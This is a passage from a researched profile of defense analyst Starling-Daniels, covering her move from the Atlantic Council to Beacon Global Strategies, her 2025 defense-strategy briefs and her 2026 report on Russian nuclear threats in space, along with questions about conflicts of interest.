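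The overlap also affects how much weight to give the commission's supporters. In June 2023 a group of technology executives and investors wrote to Austin endorsing all ten recommendations. The signers included executives from two sponsors, Palantir and Applied Intuition, and two people the final report lists as industry commissioners, Mark Brunner of Primer and Doug Philippone of Snowpoint Ventures. Their letter shows that the industry wanted these reforms, but it was not an independent review of them.

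## What has she done since leaving the director's post?

Starling-Daniels left the director's post in the second half of 2025 or the first days of 2026 and joined Beacon Global Strategies as a vice president. She remained affiliated with the Atlantic Council as a nonresident senior fellow. She and John Klein, another Council fellow, wrote a long report on Russian threats to satellites, which the Council published in January 2026.

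### When she left

The last dated publication to call her director is a brief on the Space Force from July 23, 2025. Its author note was probably current, because the brief cites a congressional document from the day before. On January 12, 2026, the Atlantic Council (2026) announced Joseph Costa as the new director of Forward Defense. She therefore left between those dates. Beacon's announcement of her hiring is undated, so it doesn't narrow the range.

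Neither announcement gives a reason for the change. The Council's announcement does not mention Starling-Daniels or identify anyone who ran the program in the meantime. Costa had been deputy assistant secretary of defense for plans and posture, the main civilian adviser to Pentagon leaders on war planning and overseas forces. Before that, he worked at the Cohen Group, a consulting firm, where he advised defense and technology executives.

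### Beacon Global Strategies

Starling-Daniels works in the National Security Technology Practice at Beacon Global Strategies, a firm founded in 2013 that sells advice on geopolitical risk, national security and defense. The practice aims to strengthen partnerships between the technology industry and national security agencies, according to *Lauren Bedula*, a biography of its head from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

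Much of this work involves helping companies deal with the government. Beacon Global Strategies' page *Whitney McNamara* describes McNamara, a senior colleague in the practice, as advising "emerging and disruptive technology companies" on working with the Defense Department. McNamara was a lead author for both of the Council's technology commissions and is a nonresident fellow there, so she and Starling now both have roles at Beacon and the Council.

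In the hiring announcement, Bedula praised Starling-Daniels's ability to "help clients translate opportunity into acquisition wins," meaning government contracts. Beacon's clients can pay for help crossing the "valley of death" that the first commission described.

Beacon Global Strategies also promotes her experience with special operations forces and the space industry. She worked on NATO early in her career, and the firm credits her with a strong understanding of the alliance's procedures and of EU rules on transatlantic defense cooperation. That knowledge could matter to an American company trying to sell in Europe.

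### The fellowship and the maritime work

According to the Atlantic Council, her fellowship is in Forward Defense, the program she used to run. Beacon's announcement links the fellowship to advisory work on the maritime industrial base (the shipyards, suppliers and workers that build and repair ships) and on wartime production. Her staff biography at the firm mentions the same work but doesn't make clear whom she advises. The Council's biography doesn't mention the advisory work.

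The subjects match two projects on the Atlantic Council's page for Forward Defense. The Revitalizing US Shipbuilding Task Force studies whether the maritime industry can meet the demands of competition and war, and the ReForge Commission covers the whole defense industry. She may well be advising one or both, but the page does not name her in connection with either.

### Three briefs for the next defense strategy

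In July 2025, while the Council still called her director, Starling-Daniels published three briefs on what the second Trump administration should put in its National Defense Strategy. They were part of a Scowcroft Center project on the subject.

She was the sole author of *A US strategy to win the next conflict* (Starling-Daniels, 2025), which set out five priorities: defending the homeland, competing with China worldwide, adapting the military to AI and autonomous machines, investing in space, and deterring nuclear and other strategic attacks on the United States. She thanked Aaron Brady, an Air Force officer on a fellowship at the Council, for his input on three sections and Mark Massa for an "indispensable contribution" to the one on strategic attacks.

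In the section on AI, Starling was more cautious than in her earlier writing. She still wanted the Pentagon to field cheap autonomous systems quickly, with expensive crewed aircraft and ships directing large numbers of them. But she warned against assuming that AI suits every situation, and wanted autonomous systems to add to existing equipment instead of replacing it, so that the military would not become dependent on them. She also listed "AI trust and assurance" among the problems the services must solve, but did not explain how.

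She adopted a way of deciding which machines a commander can accept losing. Planners used to distinguish mainly between ammunition they expected to use up and valuable platforms they tried to protect. The newer scheme adds two categories in between: "attritable" systems, which are cheap enough that losing them hardly matters, and mid-range uncrewed systems, which a commander would prefer to keep but can risk. Commanders then have options besides risking an expensive aircraft or doing nothing.

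The second brief, *A pivot to China—not Asia*, is about her priority on China. Starling-Daniels, Brady and Luetkefend (2025) agreed with the administration that China should come first, but thought it would be a mistake to treat China as a problem only in the Indo-Pacific. China has invested in ports, mines and space facilities in Latin America, Africa and Europe. They argued that in a war, China could use these to gather information and tie down American forces far from the main fighting.

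A worldwide contest with China could justify almost any commitment, which would defeat the purpose of setting priorities. Starling-Daniels and colleagues tried to avoid this by keeping most conventional forces for the Indo-Pacific. In Africa and Latin America, they would rely on special operations forces, intelligence and small regional headquarters. This limits the resources required but leaves open which Chinese investments are worth opposing.

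For the Indo-Pacific itself, they wanted more long-range weapons, more ships and aircraft to move supplies, and better protection for bases. They argued that Marines and other troops meant to fight at close range should stay in Japan and the Philippines, because moving them to islands farther east would put China out of their reach. Bombers and long-range missile units could operate from those islands. They also warned that a war with China could spread to North Korea, so the Pentagon would have to decide whether its forces in the region should prepare for both.

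To pay for this, they would spend less on armored brigades, large surface warships and short-range fighters, and they questioned whether the Navy still needed so many aircraft carriers. Europe would keep American command systems, intelligence, logistics and nuclear protection, but the United States should consider withdrawing ground combat troops and some fighters. Starling had argued for permanent armored bases in 2021, and the brief still includes a parenthetical note that permanently stationing a brigade in Poland would improve security in Eastern Europe at relatively low cost.

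In the third brief, *Invest in space or lose the strategic high ground*, Brady and Starling-Daniels (2025) argued that the armed forces depend on satellites to find targets, communicate and navigate, so losing control of space would weaken every service. The administration had requested almost $40 billion for the Space Force for fiscal year 2026, while a bill in Congress offered about $29 billion. Brady and Starling-Daniels thought too little of the budget remained for fighting over space, because 78 percent went to supporting the other services.

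They recommended that the Space Force's budget grow by at least 10 percent a year, and thought 15 to 20 percent more realistic. In a budgeting exercise, Forward Defense found a way to raise it by $15 billion, to $44 billion, while keeping total defense spending within 5 percent of its current level. That one-year increase of about half is much steeper than the growth rates they recommended. Possible savings included cutting two Army brigades and two aircraft carriers. They would have preferred a larger defense budget, which would avoid adding risk elsewhere.

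They also wanted the government to support another company able to launch heavy satellites, since the main national security launch program relied on only two, SpaceX and the United Launch Alliance. They wrote that the Pentagon should buy commercial services when it can, but not hand critical missions to a single provider.

The administration published its strategy on January 23, 2026. CSIS's *What Does the Trump Administration's New National Defense Strategy Say About China?* notes that the strategy discussed China differently from earlier ones but still emphasized deterring it in the Indo-Pacific. This fits part of what Starling-Daniels and her co-authors had recommended. But they had based their briefs on what the administration was already reported to be planning, so the overlap is not evidence that they influenced the strategy.

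### A nuclear weapon in orbit

Two days earlier, the Council had published her latest report, *Countering Russian escalation in space* (Klein and Starling-Daniels, 2026). It considers three kinds of Russian attack: a nuclear explosion in low-Earth orbit, which would be by far the worst; the destruction of satellites in ways that scatter debris; and attacks on commercial satellites.

In February 2024 the US government confirmed that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites. Russia denies it. That April, Russia vetoed a UN Security Council resolution reaffirming the Outer Space Treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, and China abstained. The report relies on the treaty to argue that such a weapon would be illegal. This is compatible with her 2021 proposal to replace the treaty, as long as a new treaty kept the ban.

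A nuclear explosion in space damages satellites with an electromagnetic pulse and with radiation that lingers in orbit. An American test in 1962 destroyed most of the satellites then in space. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency has estimated that an explosion in low-Earth orbit would make the region unusable for 300 days.

This threatens the Pentagon's main method of protecting its satellites, which is to spread their work across many small ones. An enemy who shoots down a few achieves little, but a single nuclear explosion could disable most satellites at that altitude. Russia would lose satellites too, but Klein and Starling-Daniels thought it might accept this because the United States depends more on space and Russian strategists often treat escalation as a way to make an opponent back down.

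For the same reason, they did not expect threats of retaliation to be reliable. Their top-ranked approach was making an attack less useful, followed by diplomacy and reassurance, with punishment last. The ranking is structured expert opinion, based on their qualitative judgments about the three scenarios.

Their fifteen recommendations follow roughly from that order. The most important are:

- building missile defenses and other means of stopping a nuclear weapon before it reaches orbit;
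- spreading satellites across several orbits, and keeping alternatives that do not depend on space;
- preparing to replace lost satellites quickly, with more factories, launch sites and radiation-resistant electronics;
- working with India and China in peacetime so that they might help to restrain Russia;
- deciding which commercial satellites the United States would defend, and announcing the decision.

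China may have its own reasons to help. In an appendix, the China specialist Dean Cheng points out that the country depends on space more than Russia does, and might see a Russian nuclear explosion there as partly intended to weaken China.

The first recommendation is the hardest to reconcile with the rest of the report. Klein and Starling-Daniels want the United States to destroy the weapon before launch or while the rocket is still climbing, and to announce that it might act first against an imminent attack. But they also expect American leaders to hesitate for moral and legal reasons, and warn against relying on them to strike first. Such a strike would also require very good intelligence about what the rocket was carrying, and it would mean attacking a nuclear power. If leaders did hesitate, the United States would have to depend on backup systems and replacement satellites.

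The space industry publication Payload summarized the report's findings in *Report How to Better Deter Russia in Orbit*. Klein discussed the report with Forbes in February, according to the Atlantic Council's *Klein quoted in Forbes article on Russian escalation in space* (2026). It is the newest item on the Council's list of her publications.

### Advising companies and publishing on policy

Starling-Daniels now works for a firm that helps companies win defense business, and she also publishes recommendations about what the Pentagon should buy. Some of the proposals in the January report, such as more satellite production, launch capacity and refueling in orbit, would bring work to space companies. Neither the report nor Beacon's pages about her list any of her clients, so readers cannot tell whether any of them would benefit.

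There is no sign that the job changed her views. She was already calling for more spending on space and more use of commercial services in July 2025, when the Council still listed her as its director. Combining the two roles is not unusual, as McNamara's positions show.

The report's author note discloses that she is a Beacon vice president who helps clients with defense, intelligence and technology, as well as a Council fellow and former director. It names the Smith Richardson Foundation as the sponsor and includes a disclaimer that the contents do not necessarily reflect the views of any institution the authors are affiliated with.

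The Council's policy on intellectual independence, as printed in the report, covers fellows and staff. It sets limits for donors but does not mention clients whom a fellow advises in another job.
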